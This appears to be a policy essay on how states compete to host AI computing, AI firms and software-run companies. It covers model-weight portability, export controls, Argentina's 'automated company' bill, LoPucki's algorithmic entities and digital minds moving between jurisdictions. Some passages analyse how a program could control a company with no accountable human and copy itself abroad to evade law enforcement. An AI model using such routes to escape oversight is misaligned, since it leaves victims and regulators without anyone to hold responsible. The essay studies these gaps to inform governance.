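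(10 − h)(100 + m) > 1,000.

If h is 4, the calculation is the same as before and more than 67 mobile clients are needed. If h is 1, 12 are enough, and if all the damage falls abroad, a single new client is enough. So who bears the harm probably matters most. Shareholders can partly protect themselves by paying less for shares in badly governed companies, which is one reason competition for charters has done less damage than Cary feared. People who live on a polluted coast have no similar way to penalize the flag state.

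Mobile clients can do the most harm when the people they affect cannot move. In Tiebout's model, families choose a town and then live with its services, so the town has a reason to serve them well. Investors can leave almost as easily as companies can, by selling their shares. An abandoned seafarer is in a much worse position, because he may lose his wages if he leaves.

A state that depends on fees will give its clients what they want, which can improve its law or weaken it. In Romano's view, this dependence makes Delaware reliable, but it also makes the state quick to respond when powerful founders threaten to leave. The effect depends largely on which clients a haven wants to keep. Liberia's largest customers need access to strict ports, while those of a small register that relies on tankers under sanctions do not.

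Other states can also change the result by refusing recognition or attaching conditions to it. American states have largely given up this power over companies, and California's attempt to keep some control failed in the Examen merger. That leaves investors and Congress as the main limits on competition for charters. Port states kept the power to turn ships away, which helps explain why the big open registries now have about the same detention rate as ships in general. In the game, refusal reduces the number of clients who would gain from moving. If it cuts m from 80 to 35, both states do best to charge 10, without anyone having to persuade the haven to raise its fee.

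## How much of AI computing can move to another country

How hard states compete for AI firms depends on how many of those firms could leave, and some parts of an AI business are much easier to move than others. A firm can copy a trained model abroad in minutes, but the data centre that runs it takes years to build and then stays where it is.

### Copying a model, building a data centre

Take a model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a link that carries 10 billion bits a second, copying it takes

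8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. A home connection a hundred times slower would need less than a day. The owner also keeps the original, so a firm can start operating in a second country without leaving the first.

The copy is no use without hardware. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 13 of them to hold the file. Two standard eight-chip servers would be enough and would draw about 20 kilowatts, but they could serve only a modest number of users. Amazon's site for the AI developer Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 megawatts of computing power, some fifty thousand times as much as the two servers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 in Tennessee is second with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is third with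 824, slightly more than the city of San Diego uses on average. These are estimates, mostly from satellite images and permits, and about a fifth of them are probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, points out that a model running in a local data centre falls behind unless its provider keeps updating it. A developer that moved abroad with its model weights but lost its data centres could keep selling its current model, but would struggle to train the next one.

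Chips are easier to move than buildings. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing capacity. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting published model weights would similarly drive users to offshore providers and unmonitored machines. Most of his evidence concerns smuggled chips and employees using forbidden AI tools, so the prediction about weights is plausible but largely untested.

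### Where the computing is

According to Epoch AI, about 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States, about 10% is in China, and about 18% is in all other countries. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). China also has many sites, but their chips are weaker. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of Colossus 2's.

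Most countries have very little AI computing. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, counted the locations where six large cloud companies rented out computing in October 2023. Only 30 countries had a location with AI chips, and eight of the nine locations offering the H100, then the best chip available, were in the United States. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a later count that found AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had equipment suitable for training models.

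This distribution could change quickly without anyone moving a data centre, because so much of the capacity is new. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. Suppose that there are 100 units today, 72 of them American, and 330 a year from now. If the United States gets half of the 230 new units, its share falls to

(72 + 115) ÷ 330 = 57%.

Developers have started to look outside North America for large data center sites. The region's share of the power in proposals for sites above 100 megawatts fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026). Many proposed sites are never built, and most of those that will open in the next year or two are already under construction. A state that wants to attract AI computing is therefore competing for sites where construction has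 not started.

### Three states with power over a data centre

The state where a data centre stands can inspect it, tax it, cut off its electricity or seize it. An operator can make possible hosts compete before it builds, but not afterwards. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described this problem for foreign-owned mines and oil wells and called it the obsolescing bargain. The host offers good terms to attract the investment, then has a strong incentive to toughen them once the money has been spent.

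AI data centres are less exposed to this than mines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's upfront cost, and operators replace them every three to six years. A host country that seized a data centre would need to replace the chips within a few years and might find it hard to buy new ones.

The operator's home state also has power, because it can give orders to its companies wherever they work. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that data stored in France would never go to American authorities without French consent. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far this power extends in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* They searched 193 countries for data centres, supercomputers and cloud projects outside the United States and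 found 775, existing and planned, worth $360 billion. Investment is a rough measure of a project's size.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
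| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

Many governments wanted to depend less on foreigners when they paid for or encouraged these projects, but companies from the host country are known to run only 11% of the investment. The unknown operators could shift the balance toward either domestic or foreign companies. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects, and probably undercount Chinese projects.

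Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is on American soil. If American companies operate 48% of the rest, the United States could claim authority over

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 76%

of the total. Epoch AI's newer figures for AI computing allow a different version. If American companies run none of the 10% in China and 56% of the 18% elsewhere, the American share is 72 + 10, or about 82%. Authority over an operator is weaker than control of the site, however. The host may forbid the operator to obey, and the operator then has to choose which government to offend.

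The third state is the one where the chip supplier is based. American companies design nearly all the leading AI chips outside China, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of them. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had information about the chips. Because operators keep needing new chips, the supplier's state can attach conditions to how the chips are used long after the data center is built.

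### The American rules on chips and weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued rules that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced AI models. The government later said that it would not enforce them, and a new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, formally removes the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This ends a control on the part of AI that moves most easily, while the United States has tightened its controls on chips.

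Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except for certain approved companies.

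The rule also covers renting. Chinese firms can avoid a ban on importing chips by using them remotely in a third country. BIS (2026), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, says the rule is meant to close this route. Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 2,500 H100 chips at 4,732 units each. The rule can also apply to chips already installed. If a data centre in Malaysia takes on a large Chinese customer next year, it will need American permission to keep serving that customer with the chips it already owns.

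These rules make it harder for an American AI firm to leave. A firm that moved its headquarters to Singapore would lose the exemption for American companies and need a licence for advanced chips in its new home country.

### What hosts offer

Gulf states offer speed, money and energy. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, where OpenAI and its partners plan to build a 1-gigawatt site called Stargate UAE. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the Emirates, compared with 24 in the United States. Using a financial model, they also estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre would be worth 3.5% more in the Emirates.

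That estimate leaves out the war with Iran. An Iranian drone has hit an Amazon data centre in the region, and Iran has publicly threatened Stargate UAE. By one estimate, $100 million of war insurance in the Gulf cost $5 million after the fighting began, 19 times the earlier price. If the war delays construction by six months, the Emirates would be 1.7% behind the United States in the model. If a longer war delays it by a year, they would be 7.8% behind, in sixth place among the ten countries studied.

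Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, would let some data centres on Saudi soil operate under a foreign state's law. Some would be data embassies for foreign governments, much like Estonia's in Luxembourg. In others, a commercial provider could host customers' data under the law of a foreign state approved by the Saudi government, and Saudi courts would help carry out that state's court orders. This would give private customers a kind of legal protection that Luxembourg gives only to governments. But the protection would depend on Saudi law, which the kingdom can change, and on guards and power lines that it controls.

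Argentina, which is also considering a bill on companies run by software, has since 2024 taxed the profits of qualifying large investments at 25% instead of 35%. Projects must be worth at least $200 million, and technology projects can qualify. The government also promises them stable rules for 30 years and lets investors take disputes to international arbitration. The promise of stable rules may be worth more than the lower tax, since it addresses Vernon's problem and investors remember earlier Argentine governments that broke their word. In October 2025 OpenAI and the company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a project there costing up to $25 billion, but the letter does not oblige them to build it.

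In September 2025, Brazil suspended federal taxes on data centre equipment for operators that used clean power and kept a tenth of their capacity for the domestic market. It did so through a provisional measure, which lapses within months unless Congress adopts it. In Chile, however, an environmental court partly reversed the permit for a Google data centre in Santiago in 2024 because of concerns about water, and Google restarted its application with a different cooling system.

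Tax offers of this kind are probably worth less to operators than faster approval. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs an American 100-megawatt data centre $543 million, out of a lifetime value of about $10 billion. Losing typical state tax incentives costs $338 million, and a doubling of electricity prices costs $441 million. The data centre can earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so an operator will pay a good deal to open sooner.

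### Slow approvals at home

Most of the delay comes from waiting for a connection to the electricity grid. The table compares the Carnegie estimates with reported waits. The estimates are often shorter because they allow for operators that start out using power from their own gas turbines.

| Country | Months from approval to first operation | Reported wait for a grid connection |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | Not given |
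| United States | 24 | 1–3 years, up to 7 in northern Virginia |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 5–7 years |
| South Korea | 40 | Not given |
| Germany | 42 | Up to 7 years |

In the Netherlands the wait can reach ten years. Richardson and colleagues found that a quarter of Dutch projects had reported setbacks, compared with 12% of projects overall, and that the Dutch setbacks were often due to environmental rules.

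The American figure assumes a site in a favourable state such as Texas, where OpenAI switched on the first part of its Abilene site in 13 months. In August 2026 Texas paused grid connections. An extra year's wait for new projects there would drop the United States from second to fifth in the Carnegie ranking, behind the Emirates, Finland, India and Canada. Operators can avoid part of the delay by installing gas turbines on site, but one of the largest manufacturers has sold out through 2028.

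An operator that leaves Germany or Texas for this reason is escaping a slow regulator rather than a strict one. The Carnegie study recommends quicker reviews over subsidies. It also calls for democracies to host more of the world's AI computing, which is a reason for it to stress obstacles that democracies can remove. But the ranking of costs follows from the fact that expensive chips earn nothing until they have power.

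### Data centres in orbit

Some companies hope to avoid the queues by putting data centres in space, where solar panels can work almost continuously. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100 in November 2025. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to operate up to a million computing satellites. An H100 uses at most 700 watts, so computing in orbit is still far smaller in scale than New Carlisle.

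Space law resembles the law of the high seas. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it, as a flag state does over a ship. Article VI makes states responsible for what their private companies do in space, and requires the "appropriate" state to authorise and continually supervise those activities. The treaty does not define "appropriate", which may be as hard to apply as the "genuine link" between a ship and its flag.

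A satellite's owner has less choice of where to register than a shipowner. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, only a launching state can register a satellite. A launching state is one that launches the satellite, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. A small state might qualify by procuring the launch, though lawyers disagree about whether a private company's purchase counts. If the rocket left from Florida, the United States would be a launching state too.

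Launching states must also pay for damage that their objects cause on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. Liberia does not owe compensation when one of its tankers spills oil, so a state that registered satellites carelessly would take a risk that ship registries avoid. But the liability convention covers physical harm, such as damage from falling debris. A state would probably owe nothing if computers on a satellite it registered ran a fraud or a dangerous AI service.

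Small states have sold access to space before. Between 1988 and 1990 Tonga, which had no satellites, claimed 16 positions above the equator for communications satellites. After satellite operators objected, Tonga reduced its claim and rented out some of the positions it kept.

Inspectors cannot board an orbital data centre in port, but it would need radio links to its customers, and states decide who may transmit to and from their territory. A state could shut the service out of its market by refusing to license the ground stations or the receivers, much as a port can turn away a ship.

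### Do AI firms leave strict regulators?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known threat to leave in May 2023, when he said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. It has since opened offices in several European cities, including Dublin, Paris and Munich.

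Firms have withheld products more often than they have moved. The table lists well-documented cases, all of them in Europe.

| Product | Withheld | Rules at issue | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Italy, from March 2023 | Data protection | April 2023 |
| Bard (Google) | EU, from May 2023 | Data protection | July 2023 |
| Meta's AI assistant | EU, from June 2024 | Data protection | March 2025, with fewer features |
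| Apple's AI features on the iPhone | EU, from October 2024 | Competition | March 2025 |
| Llama models that handle images (Meta) | EU, from July 2024 | "Unpredictable" regulation, in Meta's words | Still excluded by the April 2025 licence |

Most of the delays lasted less than a year, and the stated reasons were mainly data protection and competition law. Europeans got the products some months late, and the firms lost revenue in the meantime. Models with downloadable weights are the exception. Meta's licence does not allow anyone based in the EU to use these models, but it cannot stop them from getting a copy. Regulators have the same difficulty. Italy blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights.

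Companies relocate less often. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and cut most of its staff in China. American restrictions on chips and investment had made being based in China a disadvantage. Meta agreed to buy the company that December, and in January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with its rules on exporting technology. Although the move had improved the company's standing with Americans, China still claimed authority over it.

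There is no comparably clear case of a leading Western developer moving its headquarters to escape an AI law. When California considered a safety bill in 2024, OpenAI warned that it might drive engineers and companies out of the state. The bill's sponsor replied that it covered any developer doing business in California, so leaving would not help. The governor vetoed the bill, giving other reasons, and signed a lighter one a year later. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state's attorney general opposed the company's corporate restructuring. OpenAI denied having such plans. The attorney general let the restructuring go ahead in October and said he had secured the company's commitment to stay.

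These cases suggest that a firm's threat to leave works mainly as voice, in Hirschman's sense, by getting the firm a better hearing. The EU can weaken the threat by applying its AI Act to any firm that sells in its market, because moving offices then gains the firm little. The record includes established firms that leave, but not founders who choose San Francisco over Paris from the start.

Some governments also fear that strict rules will make them lose their lead over a rival power, even if no firm moves. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes three assumptions behind it. The first is that a faster country gains a lasting lead. He replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The second is that regulation greatly slows innovation. He argues that clear rules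 often help firms by reducing uncertainty, and cites research that found environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. The third is that racing makes a country safer. He argues that it spreads dangerous capabilities to rivals and criminals, so each state's attempt to get ahead puts them all at greater risk, as in the game where both states cut their fees and both earn less.

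His first reply is weaker for computing than for models. The American lead in hardware is large and has lasted, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. The evidence on environmental rules comes mostly from industries with heavy equipment fixed in place, which are more like data centres than like a software firm with a few hundred staff.

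The rapid spread of models also weakens the case for one country regulating alone. If rivals catch up within months, a country loses little by slowing its own developers, but slowing them also protects it less, because its residents can soon download a similar model from a developer it does not regulate.

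## Legal homes for companies run by software

A copied model can run on rented chips in another country, but someone has to rent them. Data centre operators want customers with a name and a way to pay, and courts only hear claims from those with a legal right to sue. In law, software is property, like the computer it runs on. When an AI agent orders something online, the contract binds the person or company it acts for.

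In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki describes a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom in bitcoin. The program could commit the crime and collect the money without any legal status, but it could not use the money to lease an office, open a bank account or sue a supplier. It could pretend to be a person, but might be found out at any time. If it controlled a company, it would not have to pretend, because people are used to dealing with companies through whichever employee represents them.

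### Bayern's two companies

In 2014 Shawn Bayern, another American law professor, argued that existing US law might already let software control a company. He relied on the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners can write almost any rules for running it into their operating agreement. The agreement could require the company to do whatever a program decides. If the only owner then left, the program would control a company with no people in it. Bayern's example was a vending machine business whose software pays people in bitcoin to install and restock the machines.

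Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, objected that an LLC without members can exist only briefly under New York law and the uniform act that many states have copied. Bayern also had a version that avoids this problem. A woman sets up two LLCs, A and B, and gives the same program control of both. She makes A a member of B and B a member of A, and then withdraws. Each company is then the other's only member.

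LoPucki thinks this would work in nearly every American state. That is his reading of the statutes, and a judge might well decide that two companies owning each other do not meet the purpose of a rule requiring a member. A legislature could also settle the question by requiring a human somewhere in the chain of ownership.

Bayern saw little harm in companies run by software. He argued that a program with one willing human helper can already do nearly everything a company can, so removing the helper adds little. LoPucki disagrees for three reasons. Most human helpers would refuse to do some things, while a program might have no such limits. Police can threaten a human helper, but not a program, with prison. And a program can copy itself into a new company in another country, while its human helper would have to move there or be replaced.

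Whether the first reason holds depends on the program, since some AI models refuse requests that many criminals would accept. LoPucki also concedes that threats can change a program's methods, though not its goals. If the goal is to make money, a large enough fine would often change the methods. The point about copying is the strongest, because no human-run company can copy itself in this way.

### LoPucki's argument

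LoPucki calls a company an algorithmic entity if a program makes its decisions without human participation. He expects people to create them for reasons including terrorism, charity, curiosity and avoiding liability for what the program does. He thinks they would do best in crime, where having nobody to arrest is the greatest advantage.

LoPucki argues that most governments could not stop algorithmic entities even if they wanted to. A company can incorporate anywhere and operate almost everywhere else, and under the internal affairs doctrine its home state's law governs how it is run. One state that allows algorithmic entities could therefore supply them to the rest of the world. If that state later banned them, the companies could move their registration to another state without moving their operations. LoPucki expects some state always to be willing, because states earn money from registering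 companies. He concludes that to stop algorithmic entities, governments would have to end the competition to sell company charters.

### Testing the steps

LoPucki has good evidence that such companies would be easy to create. He formed a Delaware corporation, BA 230 Corporation, whose charter replaced the board of directors with an LLC as manager. The state accepted the filing, though that does not mean it ruled the arrangement lawful. He also examined company law in Britain, Germany, Switzerland, China, India, Japan, the Cayman Islands and a free trade zone in the United Arab Emirates. All eight require a company to have at least one member or shareholder, but let another company fill that role. Most also require a human director or representative. He found that these people had to have real independence only in Switzerland and China. Elsewhere an owner could hire someone who follows instructions,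 and two such professionals had each held more than 4,000 directorships.

Some places have gone further and passed laws for organisations run through software on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Wyoming let them register as LLCs in 2021, and the Marshall Islands followed with its own law in 2022.

LoPucki illustrates the next step, that at least one state will always be willing, with ten states that each have a 90% chance of banning algorithmic entities. A program with a company in all ten could expect to survive in one. If the states decide independently, the chance that at least one allows them is

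1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%,

and with thirty states it is 96%. But governments watch one another and sometimes act together, as more than 140 jurisdictions did on the minimum tax. If all ten states followed the same agreement, a program would gain nothing by spreading its companies among them.

His argument is weakest on recognition. Recognition by other states doesn't guarantee a company a bank account, chips or customers. Since 2018 American banks have had to ask most new company customers to name at least one person with significant control over the company. Bayern's two companies would have nobody to name. They could hire someone to claim control, but the claim would be false unless that person could overrule the program, and then a human would be in charge. LoPucki makes the same point about companies listed on the stock market, which an algorithmic entity could secretly control only by committing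 securities fraud. Such an entity could avoid banks by using cryptocurrency, but not every landlord or cloud provider accepts it.

LoPucki also argued that governments cannot regulate what they cannot identify, and that most American states never asked who controlled the companies they registered. He noted that a bill requiring companies to disclose this had been before Congress for nine years and had little chance of passing. Congress passed it in January 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which were nearly all of those the law covered.

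Competition for fees gives most American states little reason to risk allowing these companies, because, as Kahan and Kamar showed, they earn almost nothing from incorporations. Delaware does earn a great deal, but from companies that need the trust of investors and other governments. A small haven with few other customers has less to lose. Other states would probably treat its companies the way port inspectors treat ships registered in Cameroon. That would make them a poor choice for honest business, though fraudsters might still find them useful.

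### Argentina's automated company

Argentina is larger and more widely trusted than the haven this reasoning predicts, and registration fees are not its main aim. In May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law, and President Javier Milei argued for the plan in an article that June. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), officials present the plan as one of three ways to attract technology investment, along with low company taxes and no regulation of AI itself.

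Article 14 of the draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) defines an "automated company" as one that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. The company must declare this status in its statutes and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for damage that its systems cause to others. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes the same definition and liability rule from the bill filed in the Senate.

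The article is short because it adds a label to existing kinds of company instead of creating a new one. An automated company therefore still needs at least one member, which may be another company. The draft also lets a single-member company own another single-member company. This would remove one obstacle to Bayern's loop, but the loop would also require repealing Argentina's long-standing rule that companies formed through reciprocal shareholdings are void.

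Articles 258 to 265 of the bill go further towards a company without people. They cover blockchain organisations that run wholly or partly by themselves under rules written into their software. The Next Web reports that such an organisation would still need a human legal representative, a human promoter with unlimited liability for the obligations the organisation takes on when it is formed, and a compliance officer wherever anti-money-laundering rules apply.

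### Who pays for the damage

Under Article 18 of the draft, the members of a company lose only what they agreed to put into it, even if it owes wages or taxes. Suppose that an automated company has assets of $50,000 and earns its owner $100,000 a year. Each year there is a 5% chance that its software does $5 million of damage to other people. The expected damage is

0.05 × $5,000,000 = $250,000 a year,

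which is more than the business earns. But the owner can lose only the company's $50,000, so his expected loss is $2,500 a year, and he will go ahead.

All limited companies create some of this problem, including the one-ship companies that shipowners use. But in an ordinary company, managers who cause serious harm may have to pay for it themselves or go to prison, which gives them a reason to be careful even when the owners are not. Governments also dealt with part of the problem in shipping by making large oil tankers carry insurance, whereas Article 14 requires no insurance.

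Judges would have one way to reach the owner. Under Article 3, a court may disregard the company and make its members or controllers pay if they used it to break the law or to frustrate other people's rights. The victim need not prove intent. Under the same article, courts must use this power sparingly, and an owner whose only fault was leaving too little money in the company might escape liability.

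Criminal law is harder to apply. *Sociedades automatizadas y responsabilidad penal* (2026), a lawyer's article in Infobae, describes a hypothetical automated company whose software pays a foreign official to win business. Argentina has been able to prosecute companies for bribery since 2018, but the statute is written for cases where a person offered or paid the bribe on the company's behalf. In the hypothetical case, no employee or director did. With a blockchain organisation, prosecutors would at least have a legal representative to pursue. But that person might have had no power to stop a payment that thousands of members voted for, and Argentine law does not punish people for acts they did not commit.

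### The Senate debate

The best-known critics came from outside Argentina. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that removing the accountable human creates the gap in liability that company law is supposed to prevent. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, wrote that an AI agent deserves no more legal standing than a laptop. Milei answered that a defined legal category would make such businesses easier to regulate, because officials would deal with a named company instead of a program that nobody answers for.

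His argument has some force, since the word "Automatizada" would at least warn customers and creditors. But the label depends on the company's own declaration. An owner who wanted to hide the software's role could still register an ordinary company and name a compliant director, so the bill would mostly identify businesses that don't mind disclosing it.

The Senate took up the bill in June, but debate stalled until the governing party revived it in committee in August (Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*). Much of the opposition had little to do with AI. At the hearing on 19 August, registry officials from La Pampa and La Rioja objected that the bill would take over provincial powers, according to El Día's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*. One law professor complained that the bill put no environmental or human rights duties on large firms. Two other specialists praised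 its more flexible rules for companies and its ways of settling their disputes.

*El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* (Beraza, 2026) reports that by the end of August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, was negotiating changes to the automated-company rules to win votes. The obvious concession would be to name people who must answer for the company, but that seemed unlikely to satisfy everyone. In September more than thirty civil society groups asked the Senate to delete Article 14 and the blockchain articles (Minutouno, *Sociedades automatizadas y DAOs en la mira*). They argued that the plan left a single legal representative as a front, and that tougher penalties or better drafting would not solve this. LoPucki's findings about professional directors support their argument, unless the person named has real power over the software and enough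 money or insurance to pay for the damage.

A separate proposal in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies, but its title includes human responsibility.

The Senate does not appear to have voted on the government's bill before the ordinary session ended on 30 November. The president decides what Congress considers in the extraordinary sessions that follow, and iProfesional's *Ley de Hojarasca* names a different deregulation bill as his priority for December. An Argentine bill lapses only if neither chamber passes it by the end of the year after its introduction, so Congress could still consider this one in 2027.

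### A person or a company

Under both Bayern's technique and the Argentine bill, the company would be the legal person, not the AI. The software would make the company's decisions, as a manager does. Any human who owned the company could replace the software, sell the business or keep the profits, and the software would have no claim against him. If an AI were itself a legal person, the money would belong to it, and it might be able to sue over being switched off.

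The difference becomes small in Bayern's loop. If nobody owns the company and nobody can overrule the program, the program can use all the company's rights as if they were its own. Bayern called the result a functional equivalent of personhood.

Several American states have gone the opposite way from Argentina. Idaho barred legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood in 2024. These laws also cover animals and natural features, and some of their supporters were more worried about lawsuits on behalf of rivers and lakes than about software. None of the three clearly stops a company from letting an AI make its decisions. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would have come much closer by also barring AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or managers.

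### Would Utah have to accept an Argentine automated company?

Utah would probably accept a software-run company formed abroad, though the US Constitution does not clearly require it to. American states must give full faith and credit to one another's laws and judgments, but not to those of foreign countries. They recognise foreign companies mainly out of comity (courtesy between governments), and the US Supreme Court has accepted since the nineteenth century that a state may refuse. But Congress's power over foreign trade limits how far a state can shut out foreign businesses.

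Utah's ban would not settle whether Argentine automated companies can do business there, because a judge would be asked to recognise a company with at least one member, not an AI. State company laws also commonly say that a foreign company with permission to do business has the same rights as a local one, and that the state does not regulate its internal affairs. Whether a human or a program makes the decisions looks like an internal affair. To keep these companies out, Utah would need a new law refusing registration to any company without a responsible human. That law would be easier to defend if it also applied to companies formed in Utah.

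An investment treaty might help the company. The United States and Argentina signed one in 1991 that requires each country, with some exceptions, to treat the other's companies no worse than its own. Either country may deny this treatment to a company that does no substantial business at home and is controlled by people from a third country or from the country denying the treatment. This is a kind of genuine link rule, and the United States could use it to deny the treatment to an Argentine company that an American used only for its paperwork. The clause would be hard to apply to a company in Bayern's loop, because no person of any nationality would control it.

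A recognized company would still be subject to Utah's consumer law. If its software defrauded a customer in Salt Lake City, the state could seize any assets the company had in Utah. A company that sold only over the internet might have none there, and the customer would then have to collect from whatever it owned in Argentina.

### A-corps

Some scholars want AI agents to have companies, and their reason is the opposite of LoPucki's fear. In 2026 Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which AI agents would run and humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

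The proposal starts from the difficulty of establishing which AI did something. One agent may consist of many copies of several models, and it can split, merge or disappear. A victim needs to connect the act to a human who can be held responsible, and the register of owners would provide that link. The law also needs to tell agents apart over time, so that a penalty falls on the ones that caused the harm. The proposal would leave this to the agents. If an A-corp had to pay for its agents' mistakes out of its own money, the agents running it would have a reason to keep out others whose goals might lead to such losses.

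The second part works only if the agents care about keeping the company's assets and the company has enough of them. An A-corp with $50,000 would be no more careful than the automated company in the earlier example. The owner register is more practical, but it needs officials who check the names. LoPucki's objection applies here, because a state that wanted the fees could register A-corps without checking the names, just as careless ship registers accept owners they know little about.

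States that rely on A-corps to identify AI agents could refuse to recognize registrations from places that don't verify owners. They would most naturally enforce this through banks and cloud providers, since an agent needs money and computing wherever its company is registered. A haven could still register companies without verifying their owners, but those companies would struggle to pay for the chips their software runs on.

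## Whether digital minds could move, and whether states would compete for them

An A-corp would have human owners, whereas a digital mind that chose its own country would act for itself. Nobody has shown that such a mind exists, and none may ever exist. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) calls digital minds "largely hypothetical" but estimates that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s, with a plausible range spanning several orders of magnitude. He counts any AI system that shows enough outward signs of a mind, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn. A system could show all of these without feeling anything, but legislators would face some of the same questions either way, since they can protect, tax or ban such systems without settling whether they feel.

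### Who decides where a mind runs

Under current law, an AI system's owner decides where it runs. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, note that an AI system cannot make an enforceable contract, and that its owner may take whatever it earns, forbid it to deal with anyone else or delete it. If firms came to own digital minds, they would probably run them wherever chips and electricity were cheap and the rules were light. When comparing places, they would include the cost of complying with laws that protect the minds. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, a claim that Abiri doubts.

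Slave owners shopped for jurisdictions in this way. When George Washington lived in Philadelphia as president in the 1790s, Pennsylvania law let enslaved people claim their freedom once an owner living there had kept them in the state for six months. Washington sent the people he enslaved out of the state before the six months were up. If a country began to free digital minds, their owners could move them abroad in minutes, before the law took effect.

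A digital mind would have more say over where it ran if some state recognised it as a person who could make contracts and own money. It would still have to rent computing, because humans own all the computers, but it could leave a bad host for a better one, at home or abroad, as long as it could pay. If it moved abroad, though, it might lose its legal status. A human migrant is legally a person in every country, even one that wants to deport her, but most other states would treat a mind that only one state recognised as a file on somebody's server. The firm that trained it might also sue to get it back.

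An English court dealt with a similar conflict in 1772. A customs official had bought James Somerset in Virginia, brought him to England, and in November 1771 had him chained aboard a ship bound for Jamaica, to be sold there. Virginian law treated Somerset as property, but the following June Lord Mansfield held that English law did not let his owner remove him by force, and freed him. A state that recognised digital persons could similarly refuse to return one, but it could protect that mind only while it ran on servers within its borders.

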